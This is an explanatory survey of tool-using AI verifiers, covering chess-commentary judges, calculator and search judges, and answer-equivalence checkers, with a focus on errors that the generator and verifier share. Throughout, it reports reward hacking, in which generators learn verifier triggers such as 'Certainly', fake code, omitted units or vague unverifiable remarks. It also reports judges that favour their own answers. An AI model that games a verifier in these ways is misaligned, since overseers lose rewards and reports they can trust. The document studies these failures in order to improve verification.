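# Checking claims with search engines, calculators, proof checkers and simulators: how far outside tools make AI verifiers independent

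## What a tool-using verifier does and why shared errors matter

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing plausibly. Much of what these models write consists of claims, such as that one drug interacts with another, that a company's revenue grew by 12%, or that a chess move loses a piece. People can check only a small share of this output because careful checking is slow and expensive. AI developers therefore leave most of the checking to software, very often a second language model.

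A verifier is a system that decides whether the output of a model, called the generator, is correct. Its verdict may serve as a grade, for instance on a benchmark, or as a reward, a number the generator is trained to increase. Some verifiers are simple programs that compare a final answer with an answer key. Most claims have no answer key, and for these the usual verifier is a language model that reads the claim and accepts or rejects it.

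Such a verifier can judge from memory, using what it learned in training. A tool-using verifier first consults an outside tool, such as a search engine, calculator, database, chess engine, proof checker or scientific simulator. Researchers have, for example, checked chess commentary against an engine and based a training reward on whether web pages contradict an answer. One hope is that the tool will reduce the number of mistakes the verifier makes. Another is that the remaining mistakes will differ from the generator's, which can matter more in training than how many there are.

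### Why training finds false acceptances

A verifier can go wrong in two directions. In a false acceptance it passes a wrong claim, and in a false rejection it fails a correct one. Reinforcement learning, the kind of training that uses rewards, treats the two very differently. The generator writes several answers to the same question, the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and the training algorithm makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used algorithm of this type, the push on answer *i* is

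Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the generator writes four wrong answers and the verifier accepts one of them. The rewards depend only on the verifier's verdicts, so their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.43. Training then pushes the generator toward the accepted wrong answer with a weight of about +1.7, and away from each of the others with a weight of about −0.6.

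A false rejection withholds a reward from a correct answer, but the generator can often still get one by giving the correct answer in another form. A false acceptance rewards a wrong answer. Once the generator produces such an answer, training makes it more frequent, which brings more reward and reinforces it further. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the reward without improving what it is meant to measure.

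Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied how verifier errors affect training by deliberately adding errors to a perfect verifier. They trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can compute every answer. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final result, and rejecting correct answers in one particular format had the same effect. False acceptances that the models could learn to trigger did far more harm. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with the original verifier. When the trigger was "python", the models learned to write imitation code with an arbitrary number as its output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. The verifier's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes, since accuracy could collapse even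 when the initial rate of false acceptance was very low.

The accuracy figures come from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors. The survey also supports the same conclusion more broadly, finding that an error does harm mainly when the generator can find and reproduce it. The evidence is narrow, though, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

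Trigger words are an extreme case. A mistake that the generator and verifier share is subtler, because the generator already makes it without having to discover it, and the verifier rewards it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment close to this situation, in which researchers replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones taken from the model's own errors. Accuracy declined steadily but did not collapse, falling by 1.5 points when a tenth of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 when all of them were. A standard correction for noisy rewards failed on these errors even when the researchers supplied the true error rates.

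### Correlated errors

Errors of generator and verifier are correlated when they fall on the same claims more often than chance would produce. Let p_G be the probability that the generator is wrong about a claim, and p_V the probability that the verifier's verdict on it is wrong. Then

P(generator wrong and verifier wrong) = p_G × p_V + covariance,

where

covariance = ρ × √(p_G(1 − p_G)) × √(p_V(1 − p_V)).

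The correlation ρ is 0 when the errors are independent. If the generator and verifier have equal error rates, ρ is 1 when they err on exactly the same claims. When both are wrong about a claim, the verifier has accepted a false claim, so the left-hand side is the fraction of all claims that are false but accepted.

Suppose a generator makes 100 claims, 20 of them wrong, and two verifiers each misjudge 20 of the 100. The first verifier's errors are independent of the generator's, so the covariance is zero and both err on a share of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the claims. This verifier passes 4 wrong claims and rejects 16 right ones. The second verifier's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the generator's. Each standard deviation is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, so the covariance is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08, and both err on 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12 of the claims. This verifier passes 12 wrong claims and rejects 8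 right ones.

| | Independent verifier | Error correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims passed (of 20) | 4 | 12 |
| Right claims rejected (of 80) | 16 | 8 |
| Correct verdicts (of 100) | 80 | 80 |
| False share of the claims that pass | 5.9% | 14.3% |

Both verifiers are 80% accurate, yet one rewards three times as many wrong claims as the other. At a correlation of 1, the verifier would approve every claim, including all 20 wrong ones, and still be 80% accurate. An evaluation that reports only a verifier's accuracy therefore leaves out most of what a developer needs to know before using the verifier as a reward.

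Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply the same identity to two models that judge the same false claims. Suppose one model accepts 10% of the claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both models accept the same 0.5% of the claims. If the first model also accepts every claim the second accepts, that share rises tenfold to 5%, although neither model's accuracy has changed.

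### How far models share their mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues measured shared errors in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They took the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and looked only at cases where two models were both wrong. The two picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more mistakes. So did more accurate models, even across companies and architectures, which suggests that improving the models will not by itself solve the problem. Part of the agreement may come from the questions, since some wrong options are closer to the truth and may attract better models. Whatever the cause,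 a verifier that makes the same mistake as the model it checks will accept the wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues then used one model as the judge, grading the other models against its answers instead of the answer key. The judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Scores were therefore too high for models weaker than the judge, and the inflation was largest for models from its own company or family. Stronger models lost marks because the judge could not credit a right answer to a question it had got wrong.

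Using the same model to answer and to verify makes errors more likely to be missed. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, found that every verifier accepted its own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, after adjusting for each verifier's overall leniency. Gorbett and colleagues tested whether taking the verifier from a different company helps, using 15 openly available models and classifiers that read each model's internal activations. Pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

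Some results are more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three leading models as verifiers of other models' work and found that their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. These figures are hard to interpret without the error rates. If overlap means shared errors as a percentage of all items that either verifier got wrong, two independent verifiers that each err on 20% of items would overlap by 11%, and two that each err on 30% would overlap by 18%. By that definition, the verifiers in the paper may be close to independent. Part of the reason may be that they were comparing a record of work with a list of requirements, which depends more on careful reading than on remembered facts.

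How often models share errors also depends on the subject. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different companies solve the same problems separately and counted how often all four gave the same wrong answer. They did so on 0.4% of the problems in a standard mathematics collection, 3% of graduate-level science questions and 14% of questions in a broad ten-option knowledge test. Agreement between models is thus fairly good evidence in mathematics, but much weaker on questions where they have all learned the same misconception, or where a fixed list of options makes their wrong answers more likely to match.

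### Why more judges do not solve it

If one judge is unreliable, it seems natural to ask several and take the majority. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this buys. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and their majority label served as the correct answer. Kohli converted the average correlation between the judges' errors, φ, into a number of independent votes:

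effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With k = 9 judges and φ = 0.391, the formula gives 2.18. As k grows, the result approaches 1/φ, so no panel of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6 independent votes. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Kohli's simulation suggests that nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time.

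People often disagree about these sentence pairs, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings, and Kohli accepts that the majority label is not always a fact. But on a different task with fixed correct answers, the panel was much more accurate (92.7%) and still came to only 1.99 effective votes. Newer models than those on this panel seem to have the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including several of the strongest available in mid-2026, and found that all of them failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics problems. Voting among those models cannot recover an answer that none of them gave, though the 5.2% estimate rests on just 17 problems.

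Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, turns the limit into a formula. Let α be the share of claims that are false, and c the share of those false claims that lie in a blind spot common to all the critics, meaning that none of them has any chance of noticing the error. Outside the blind spot each critic catches a false claim with probability s. If *m* critics work independently and a single objection is enough to remove a claim, the share of false claims left over is

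α × [c + (1 − c)(1 − s)ᵐ].

Adding critics shrinks the second term toward zero but doesn't change the first, so the total can't fall below αc. Suppose that 20 of 100 claims are false, that 30% of those lie in the blind spot, and that each critic catches half of the rest. One critic leaves 13 false claims, three leave about 8, ten leave just over 6, and no number of critics leaves fewer than 6. Adding critics also increases false rejections. If each critic wrongly objects to 10% of the correct claims, ten critics will together object to 65% of them. Getting below αc requires reducing c, and Gutiérrez lists things that could do this, including new sources of evidence, tools, human expertise and formal checks. If anything, the model overstates how much panels of critics help, because it treats critics as fully independent outside the blind spot.

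The critics' own verdicts cannot show how large the blind spot is. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a version of this for judges that give numerical scores. If every judge overrates confident-sounding answers by the same amount, the scores look exactly as they would if those answers really were that much better. The judges' close agreement will look like reliability, and only a measurement from outside the panel can tell the two situations apart. Averaging the scores does not remove the error, and a generator that writes many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score will tend to select for it. Their bound on the resulting overstatement grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is slow but has no upper limit.

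### Five steps at which a tool-using verifier can fail

A tool can supply the outside measurement, but the verifier that uses the tool is still a language model. The verifier, or a separate program, usually starts by splitting a text into atomic claims, which are single statements that can be checked without the rest of the text. The check of each claim can then go wrong in five places. The failure rates below for skipped tools, faulty inputs and ignored results come from tests of general-purpose AI agents, so a verifier's rates may differ.

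1. Choosing the tool. The verifier may pick an unsuitable tool or none at all. Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, gave 19 models 750 tasks that required a lookup. The models skipped the tool in 12% to 29% of them.

2. Writing the query or input. The verifier has to turn the claim into search terms, a formula, a chess position or a formal statement. Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Atlas*, attributed 6.9% of some 6,900 failures to malformed inputs. A well-formed input that asks the wrong question is harder to spot, because the tool returns a perfectly good result for it.

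3. What the tool returns. A search can miss the relevant document, a document can be false, and a simulator can leave out part of the physics. In *Peerify* (2026), a test in which models checked statements about scientific papers, the supporting passage never reached the verifier in 36% of 150 errors that the researchers inspected by hand.

4. Reading the return. Soni's tools returned values that contradicted what a model had probably memorized. Most models used the returned value once they had it, but Llama-3.1-8B called the tool and then ignored the result in 30% of tasks. A model can also read too much into a result. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which Gemini 3 Flash called a tool that compared only the times in a set of records, and took its approval as confirmation of the records as a whole, although the places in them did not fit together.

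5. Turning the return into a verdict. The verifier must decide whether the evidence settles the claim. In 55% of the *Peerify* errors it had the right passage and still withheld approval, because the passage did not repeat some fine detail word for word.

Only the tool's output comes from outside the verifier model, and even that depends on the query. The model relies on what it already knows to choose the tool, write the input, read the result and reach a verdict, so it can repeat the generator's mistakes at any of these steps. A verifier that has learned the same false fact as the generator has little reason to look it up. If both have learned the same wrong formula, the verifier may enter it into a calculator and correctly calculate the wrong quantity. The tool's output can also contain a shared error, as when a search engine returns documents that repeat a falsehood both models learned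 from similar text.

Whether a verifier wrongly rejects or wrongly accepts a claim matters as much as where the failure occurs. Both kinds of *Peerify* error are false rejections, which deny a generator some reward for correct work. But when a verifier skips a lookup because a claim seems familiar, it accepts false claims where it shares the generator's error.

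## Checking chess commentary with an engine

Chess is a good setting for studying these failures because the tool is almost never wrong. A chess engine is a program that searches possible continuations and estimates which side is ahead. Engines play far better than any human. Many claims about a position, such as whether a bishop attacks a square, can be checked from the rules alone. If a verifier with such tools accepts a false claim, the fault is usually in how the language model used them.

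Language models are much weaker at chess than engines. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had several models play 32 games each against engines of known strength. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached ratings of 2071 and 2201 on the scale of the chess site Lichess, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730. Such models still explain moves confidently, and a language model judging the explanations may miss their errors. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026) built ACT-Eval, a verifier that uses tools to check such explanations, and tested the same judge with and without its tools.

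### From a comment to a verdict

ACT-Eval takes a position, a move and a comment explaining the move. A language model (GPT-5.4 in the main experiments) splits the comment into atomic claims, then splits each claim into sub-claims narrow enough to check with a tool. Every sub-claim must include the moves that lead to the position it describes, because "White can capture the bishop" may be true only after a particular exchange. A smaller model then labels each sub-claim by type, such as threat, plan or move quality, and the judge receives instructions for that type.

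GPT-5.4 also acts as the judge. It has more than 15 tools, most of which only apply the rules of chess to report what is on a square, which squares a piece attacks or whether a sequence of moves is legal. The others use Stockfish, a leading chess engine, to find the best moves and measure how much a given move worsens the player's position. The judge chooses the tools, writes the inputs and can combine several results. It must call at least one tool per claim, though it could settle some sub-claims from memory. A claim passes only if all its sub-claims hold. Claims that no tool can settle, such as remarks about how well the pieces work together, do not count toward the score.

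In the paper's worked example, White's queen moves from b1 to e4. According to the comment, the move centralizes the queen, attacks the bishop on b4 and prepares to infiltrate Black's position along the e-file. The judge confirmed that the queen had moved to e4, a central square. It then checked which squares the queen attacks from there. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (Kim, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), which uses a nearly identical judge, prints part of the answer, a list that includes c4 but not b4. Another piece must therefore be standing on c4, blocking the queen's attack on the bishop. A black pawn on e5 also blocks the queen's path along the e-file. Only one of the three sub-claims holds, so the claim as a whole fails.

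Even here the judge had to do part of the checking itself. The tool shows that the queen does not attack b4, but the judge inferred from the blocked file that no infiltration was possible. The judge also had to enter the right position. If it had entered the position before the move, when the queen was still on b1, the same query would have returned an accurate answer about the wrong position.

### How much the tools helped the judge

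To measure what the tools contributed, Hebbar and colleagues took 29 claims that four chess players had all marked as wrong with high confidence, and had GPT-5.4 judge the same sub-claims again without tools. Tools cut the share of errors the judge missed from 48% to 21%, or from about 14 of the 29 to about 6. They credit the tools with most of the judge's ability to detect errors, which seems too strong, since the judge caught about 15 of the errors without tools and 23 with them.

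With so few claims, the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 10% to 38% with tools and from 31% to 66% without. Both versions judged the same claims, so a paired comparison is more informative, but its result depends on how often the tools made the judge miss an error it had caught from memory. Chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time if that never happened, and about 6% of the time if it happened three times.

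The choice of claims also favors the judge with tools. The 29 errors come from a sample of 50 claims, of which that judge had rejected 35 and accepted 15. Based on the counts above, 23 of the rejected claims and 6 of the accepted ones were confirmed errors. If the judge had accepted about half of the sample, as it did with most of the commentary it graded, and the error rates in each group had stayed the same, its miss rate would have been about 38%. The test also contained no correct claims, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored perfectly.

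### A judge with engine data that did not check facts

Access to an engine does little good if the judge isn't asked to check whether the statements are true. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (Kim, Goh and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier judge, GCC-Eval. It receives an engine's evaluation along with the comment, but rates the comment's relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency on a scale from 1 to 5.

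Hebbar and colleagues ran both judges on 1,948 comments by four models, two of which wrote both with and without tools. ACT-Eval found 451 comments in which at least half of the sub-claims were false, and GCC-Eval gave 33.5% of these a relevance score of 4 or more. GPT-5.4 without tools received scores that high on 96.9% of its comments in this group and on 96.9% of all its comments. For the small model Qwen3-8B, the figures were 8.0% and 7.4%. GCC-Eval's scores therefore differed between fluent and clumsy models, but hardly between a model's true and false comments. A reward for reinforcement learning has to separate those true and false comments, because the training compares several answers by the same model.

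GCC-Eval has no scale for correctness, which Kim, Goh and colleagues left to human raters. Five strong players gave GPT-4o's comments 0.36 out of 1 for correctness, compared with 0.62 for comments that people had posted on a chess forum. But GCC-Eval scored GPT-4o's comments higher on all four of its scales, with 0.79 against 0.51 for relevance. The paper nonetheless proposes GCC-Eval as a training objective, which would probably train a generator to write fluent comments whether or not they are true.

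### Reliable rejections and unreliable acceptances

The sample of 50 claims also gives some idea of how far to trust ACT-Eval. The four players, with Lichess ratings between 1800 and 2200, saw the board and an engine's analysis but not the judge's verdicts. On average they agreed with the judge on 74.5% of the claims, and pairs of players agreed with each other on 73% to 91%. By this measure the judge is about as good as another player.

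That average covers both verdicts, but the players agreed with the judge far more often when it rejected a claim (83% to 94% of the time, depending on the player) than when it accepted one (14% to 57%).

Several things make the acceptances look worse than they are. There were only 15, and the researchers counted "mostly correct" as incorrect, although the judge was instructed to read informal phrases charitably. The sample also included weak commentators, whose accepted claims are less likely to be true than those of strong ones. Still, all four players had confirmed with high confidence that about 6 of the 15 accepted claims were wrong, so strict counting cannot explain the whole difference.

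For someone comparing commentators, this asymmetry mainly means that the published error rates are probably too low. It matters much more if the verdict is used as a training reward, because training amplifies false acceptances.

ACT-Eval's instructions suggest that it could accept some false or empty claims from a generator. It accepts a claim that a move "threatens" another move whenever the other move is legal, even if that move would achieve nothing. It accepts a plan if the next step is possible. For some sequences, it fills in the opponent's replies at random and accepts a claim that a side "can play" a move if the move works in one of up to three samples. These rules are sensible for interpreting human annotators, but a generator trained against them could be rewarded for describing empty threats. It could also write more vaguely, since remarks that no tool can check are not penalized.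 Hebbar and colleagues used ACT-Eval only for grading, so nobody has yet seen a model exploit these rules.

One way to avoid this problem is to judge the claims without a language model. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, first trained models to write their chess analysis in a fixed form, with every claim in a predictable place. A simple program could then extract each claim, such as a capture, a check or an estimated chance of winning, and compare it with the rules of chess or stored Stockfish results, without a model having to choose a tool or interpret its output.

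They compared this reward with one that depended only on the chosen move. With either reward, Qwen3-8B chose the best move in 53% to 54% of positions. The average error in its estimated winning chances grew from 31 to 45 percentage points under the move-only reward, but fell to 22 points when the reward also covered the claims. To guard against obvious tricks, the researchers gave no reward for a missing claim and, when measuring the quality of the analysis, counted repeated analyses of the same move only once. The move-only reward did lead the model to analyze fewer different moves.

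In another comparison, a language model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the analysis during training. The resulting model's output tended to include thinking out loud and self-questioning, which the researchers took as a sign that the grading had rewarded the appearance of careful reasoning. Two other language models rated its analysis below that of the model trained on checked claims. However, the fixed form limits the program to the kinds of claim its designers planned for, so checking ordinary commentary still requires something that can interpret it.

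### When the judge misreads the engine

In an appendix, Hebbar and colleagues looked at claims on which GPT-5.4 and a second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, disagreed. One claim was that once Black's knight goes to c6, White cannot stop it from going on to b4. GPT-5.4 tried several White replies, found that the knight could still reach b4, and marked the claim false, even though this finding supported it. Gemini tested the natural way to stop the knight, a pawn move to a3, and found that it would seriously damage White's position, so it accepted the claim. The judge's instructions define "cannot" in chess commentary as meaning there is no good way to do something, but GPT-5.4 still got it wrong. It made similar mistakes with words like "forced" and "must".

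These mistakes were false rejections. Gemini also caught errors that GPT-5.4 had accepted, including false statements about the board and faulty sequences of moves. In both kinds of disagreement, the tools had returned correct results.

Both judges also scored the same commentary by three models, and the table shows the share of sub-claims that each judge marked as false.

| Author of the commentary | GPT-5.4 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge |
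|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 9.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.5% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.3% | 15.3% |

The paper emphasizes that both judges rank the three commentary authors in the same order and that GPT-5.4 does not put itself first. But each judge found fewer errors in its own commentary than the other judge did. On DeepSeek's commentary, which neither judge wrote, they differed by only one point.

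Correlated errors would produce this pattern. But some of GPT-5.4's objections to Gemini's commentary were mistaken, which explains part of the gap. Gemini may also be the better judge of chess, since its commentary had the lowest error rate under both judges. Humans would have to judge the disputed claims to show how much each explanation contributes. Until then, the table is a reason to doubt that a correct tool makes a verifier independent of a generator built on the same model.

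### Tools for the commentator

The models that write commentary can also use the tools, and the effect of this is easily confused with the effect of giving tools to the judge. In their main experiment, Hebbar and colleagues gave the judge its tools throughout and varied only whether the commentators had them. With tools, the share of false sub-claims fell from 22.0% to 9.2% for GPT-5.4, from 20.8% to 13.4% for Claude Opus 4.7, from 10.0% to 6.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 36.7% to 14.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The tools also introduced a new kind of failure, with Gemini producing no comment on 29.8% of the positions because it was still calling tools when it reached the ten-round limit.

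The largest gain was in recognizing bad moves. GPT-5.4's score, which reflects both missed bad moves and false alarms, rose from 12.5 to 97.6 out of 100. Stockfish supplied both the commentator's information and the test's correct answers, so the result mainly shows that GPT-5.4 can pass on the engine's output.

A comment can be factually correct without explaining the move. For 125 positions, the researchers had lists of the points expert annotators had made. GPT-5.4 covered 44.6% of these points without tools and 44.0% with them, although Claude and DeepSeek improved considerably. In one position, a queen check on h4 forces White's king to g1, after which Black can sacrifice a rook to win White's queen. One comment praised the queen check and described the attack defensibly, but never mentioned the sacrifice. It passed the factual check and covered none of the expert points.

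Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, found the same weakness in a stricter test. They asked eight models for features that distinguish positions after a good move from those after a weaker one, and tested the answers on further positions produced with Stockfish. The best model averaged 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many features, such as White having bishops on c1 and g2, were true of the examples but had little to do with the advantage. If a reward counted only true claims, a generator could earn it with remarks like these.

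Using an engine during training has a similar limit. Bhaskar and colleagues trained a small model on its own explanations over several rounds, and used Stockfish to discard those that recommended worse moves. They had no comparable check on the prose. The model's rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to that of a typical grandmaster, but a language-model judge gave its use of chess concepts 2.76 out of 5, below all three general-purpose models in the comparison. The researchers suggest that invented tactical patterns can pass from one round to the next.

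Giving the commentator and the judge the same tools also makes the remaining errors harder to find. When GPT-5.4 writes with tools, most of the obvious mistakes about where the pieces stand disappear. Most remaining errors are about whether a tactical idea works, which is harder to check with a single query. If GPT-5.4 misreads a tool's result while writing a comment, it may misread the same result when judging the comment and count the false claim as correct.

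## Judges with calculators and search on numerical and factual answers

Few subjects have a tool as reliable as a chess engine. A judge of everyday answers may face a list of dates and then a page of algebra, and must first work out which tool applies, if any. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Findeis, Weers and colleagues from Apple and the University of Cambridge tested how much search and code execution help by adding them to judges that developers already used.

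The judges compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, so guessing would be right half the time. In the extended version, a language model first responds to set questions about each answer, such as whether it contains arithmetic that needs careful checking, and its responses determine which tools run. A fact checker splits the answer into atomic claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, and searches the web for support, up to three times per claim by default. A mathematics checker runs short programs to test the calculations, and a third tool tests program code. The model then receives both answers with all the tool results and chooses between them. If no tool seems useful for either answer, the original judge decides.

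### Search compared with a better prompt

To test the fact checker, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write two answers of several sentences to each of 100 questions. They inserted one to three false details, such as a wrong name, number or date, into one answer of each pair. GPT-4o picked the more accurate answer 63% of the time with a simple prompt and 81% of the time with the tools. Three non-expert human annotators averaged 77% when they chose an answer, and called 18% of the pairs a tie.

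A longer prompt from the ArenaHard judge raised GPT-4o's score from 63% to 78% without tools. Adding the tools to that judge raised the score to 80%. The prompt alone gained 15 points, compared with 18 for search, at a much lower cost.

The 81% and 80% results are also nearly the same measurement, because the researchers reused the same tool runs and final decisions for both, and the original judge took over on only about 2% of the pairs. Search thus added about two pairs in a hundred to a well-prompted judge's results.

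Search could still help, because this test could not show its main advantage, which is catching errors that the judge shares with the generator. Under the ArenaHard prompt, the judge writes its own answer before comparing the two responses. That helps a judge notice a wrong date if it has learned the right one, but a judge that has learned the same wrong date as the generator will repeat it. The researchers inserted the errors in this test by hand, so there was no particular reason for GPT-4o to share them. A test with errors that models make on their own might have favored search more.

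GPT-4o did no better with search and a code interpreter than without tools when the researchers left out the surrounding procedure. With the longer prompt, it often failed to give its verdict in the required format. The researchers also inspected 30 errors on general tasks outside the tools' intended subjects. The judge was wrong both with and without tools in 18 of them and had used an unsuitable tool in 9, with 6 errors in both groups. Some of these involved dangerous requests that a model should refuse, where the judge ran the fact checker on both answers and preferred the more accurate one to the refusal.

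### When the wrong answers are the judge's own

The mathematics results were mixed. In one test, judges chose between the correct solution and GPT-4o's solution to each of 116 school-level word problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve. Judges with tools picked the correct solution only about 56% of the time, and GPT-4o with the ArenaHard prompt and no tools did better than any of them. Tools helped every judge a great deal on difficult programming problems but lowered accuracy by up to 9 points on simple ones.

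In a second test, with 483 problems from the RewardMATH collection, the researchers paired each correct solution with one chosen at random from nine wrong ones. Tools raised GPT-4o's score from 75% to 93% with the simple prompt and from 88% to 93% with the ArenaHard prompt.

Shared errors may explain the difference between the two tests. GPT-4o had produced every wrong solution in the first test, so a judge built on GPT-4o was likely to find each one convincing and repeat its mistake when checking it. The second test did not select for GPT-4o's mistakes. This is only a plausible explanation, because the problems and the style of the solutions also differed. Faulty answer keys can explain very little, since the researchers solved the 116 problems themselves and found only two wrong labels. The first test is still more relevant for a developer who wants to train a model with a judge from the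 same family.

### Themis, an early reward model that called tools

An earlier paper, *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2023), introduced Themis, a reward model that could use seven tools, including a calculator, a translator, a calendar and Google search. A reward model is a language model that outputs a score instead of a verdict in words. Before scoring an answer, Themis writes down whether it needs a tool, calls the tool if so, records the result and explains what follows from it.

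Across eight groups of tasks, Themis gave the better answer the higher score in 93.3% of cases, compared with 75.6% for the same underlying model without tools. Most of the gain came from tasks other than arithmetic, such as translation, where accuracy rose from 34% to 91%. On the calculator tasks, it rose from 94.2% to 98.1%, but only from 98.1% to 98.7% when the researchers trained a separate model for each tool. A model that is right 98% of the time without a calculator has little room to improve with one, so these tasks are weak evidence about harder calculations. On the Google search tasks, Themis did worse than the model without tools (65% against 72%) when it was trained on all the tools together.

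It is less clear how well the gains carry over to other tests. Li and colleagues report that Themis also beat ordinary reward models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. But when Findeis and colleagues ran Themis on their own data, it scored 48.0% to 49.5%, about the same as guessing. They caution that their setup may be to blame, and the code tool needs test cases that ordinary comparison data do not include. However, a second group, whose comparison of judges appears below, also found Themis close to chance. GPT-4 wrote the tool-use examples and many of the wrong answers in the original data, and Themis may have learned patterns specific to them.

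### Units, rounding and equivalent forms

Checking is easier with a reference answer, because the verifier only has to decide whether two answers are equivalent. Even that can take calculation. In a physics problem about a block sliding down a moving wedge, a model's answer was

t = 8√(5 + 2.5√3) / 5 seconds,

while the reference answer was

t = √(1604(2 + √3) / 505) seconds.

In *CoSineVerifier*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to use a Python interpreter and a unit converter for such comparisons. The model evaluated both expressions, got 4.89 and 3.44, and rejected the answer.

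The verifier's instructions define which answers are equivalent. Two mathematical answers match if they agree after simplification or after rounding to two decimal places, so 2.909 matches 32/11. If a question has several answers, they may be given in any order unless the question specifies one. The verifier should convert units where necessary and accept the right number without a unit.

These rules prevent many false rejections but cause some false acceptances. Applied literally, rounding to two decimal places makes 0.001 equal to 0.004. If the reference answer is 16 km, a generator that wrongly gets 16 m fails if it writes "16 m" but passes if it writes only "16". A generator trained against this verifier could therefore learn to omit units.

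CoSineVerifier was right in 96.6% of cases on VerifyBench, a general test of answer checking, 91.9% on a harder version and 89.7% on SCI-Bench, a scientific test. OpenAI's o3, a far larger model without the tools, scored 96.1%, 88.7% and 87.5%. The model that Feng and colleagues trained to make CoSineVerifier originally scored 94.7%, 84.1% and 82.4%. Some of the improvement over that model comes from the special training, and the comparison does not include a verifier with the same training but no tools.

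The researchers also used CoSineVerifier as the reward when training a model on competition mathematics. They report gains of 1.7 to 6.6 percentage points on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 1.8 to 6.0 on the 2025 AIME, and it consistently outperformed the other verifiers they tried. Weaker verifiers, including one that only applied fixed rules, gave the model less accurate rewards for answers in unfamiliar forms.

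CoSineVerifier learned to call tools before it learned to use them well. After the first stage of training, its verdicts were right in 76.9% of the cases in which it called a tool. Reinforcement learning raised this to 90.0%, so one in ten of these verdicts was still wrong, even though the tools calculate exactly.

One of the paper's examples shows how such an error can arise. A model gave an energy level of a molecule as −7.00 kJ/mol, and the reference was 5.48 × 10²² eV/mole. The verifier entered 7.0 into the unit converter, without the minus sign, and got 4.37 × 10²². It correctly rejected the answer because the numbers differed. But if the model had answered −8.78 kJ/mol, dropping the minus sign would have produced a match, and the verifier would probably have accepted an answer with the wrong sign.

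The training data may also have left shared mistakes uncorrected. Feng and colleagues had three models judge 1.14 million answers three times each and kept the roughly 63,000 on which the nine verdicts were not unanimous. This removed every example on which all three models made the same mistake each time. For the cases with the most disagreement, they used repeated votes by o3 as the label. Training on these data can teach a verifier to settle cases that models find difficult, but gives it few chances to correct an error that all of them make confidently.

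### No general advantage for judges with tools

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares "agentic" judges, which carry out explicit checks, with judges that only reason about the text. Four of the five agentic judges can use tools, and the fifth combines several verifiers that each look at a different aspect of the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct choices on three collections of answer pairs. The researchers used published scores where they could find them and ran the judges themselves otherwise.

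| | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Themis | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| Three other agentic judges | 68.9 to 87.6 | 60.4 to 66.9 | 44.8 to 51.9 |
| Three reasoning judges without tools | 80.1 to 86.0 | 70.4 to 73.9 | 64.6 to 67.7 |

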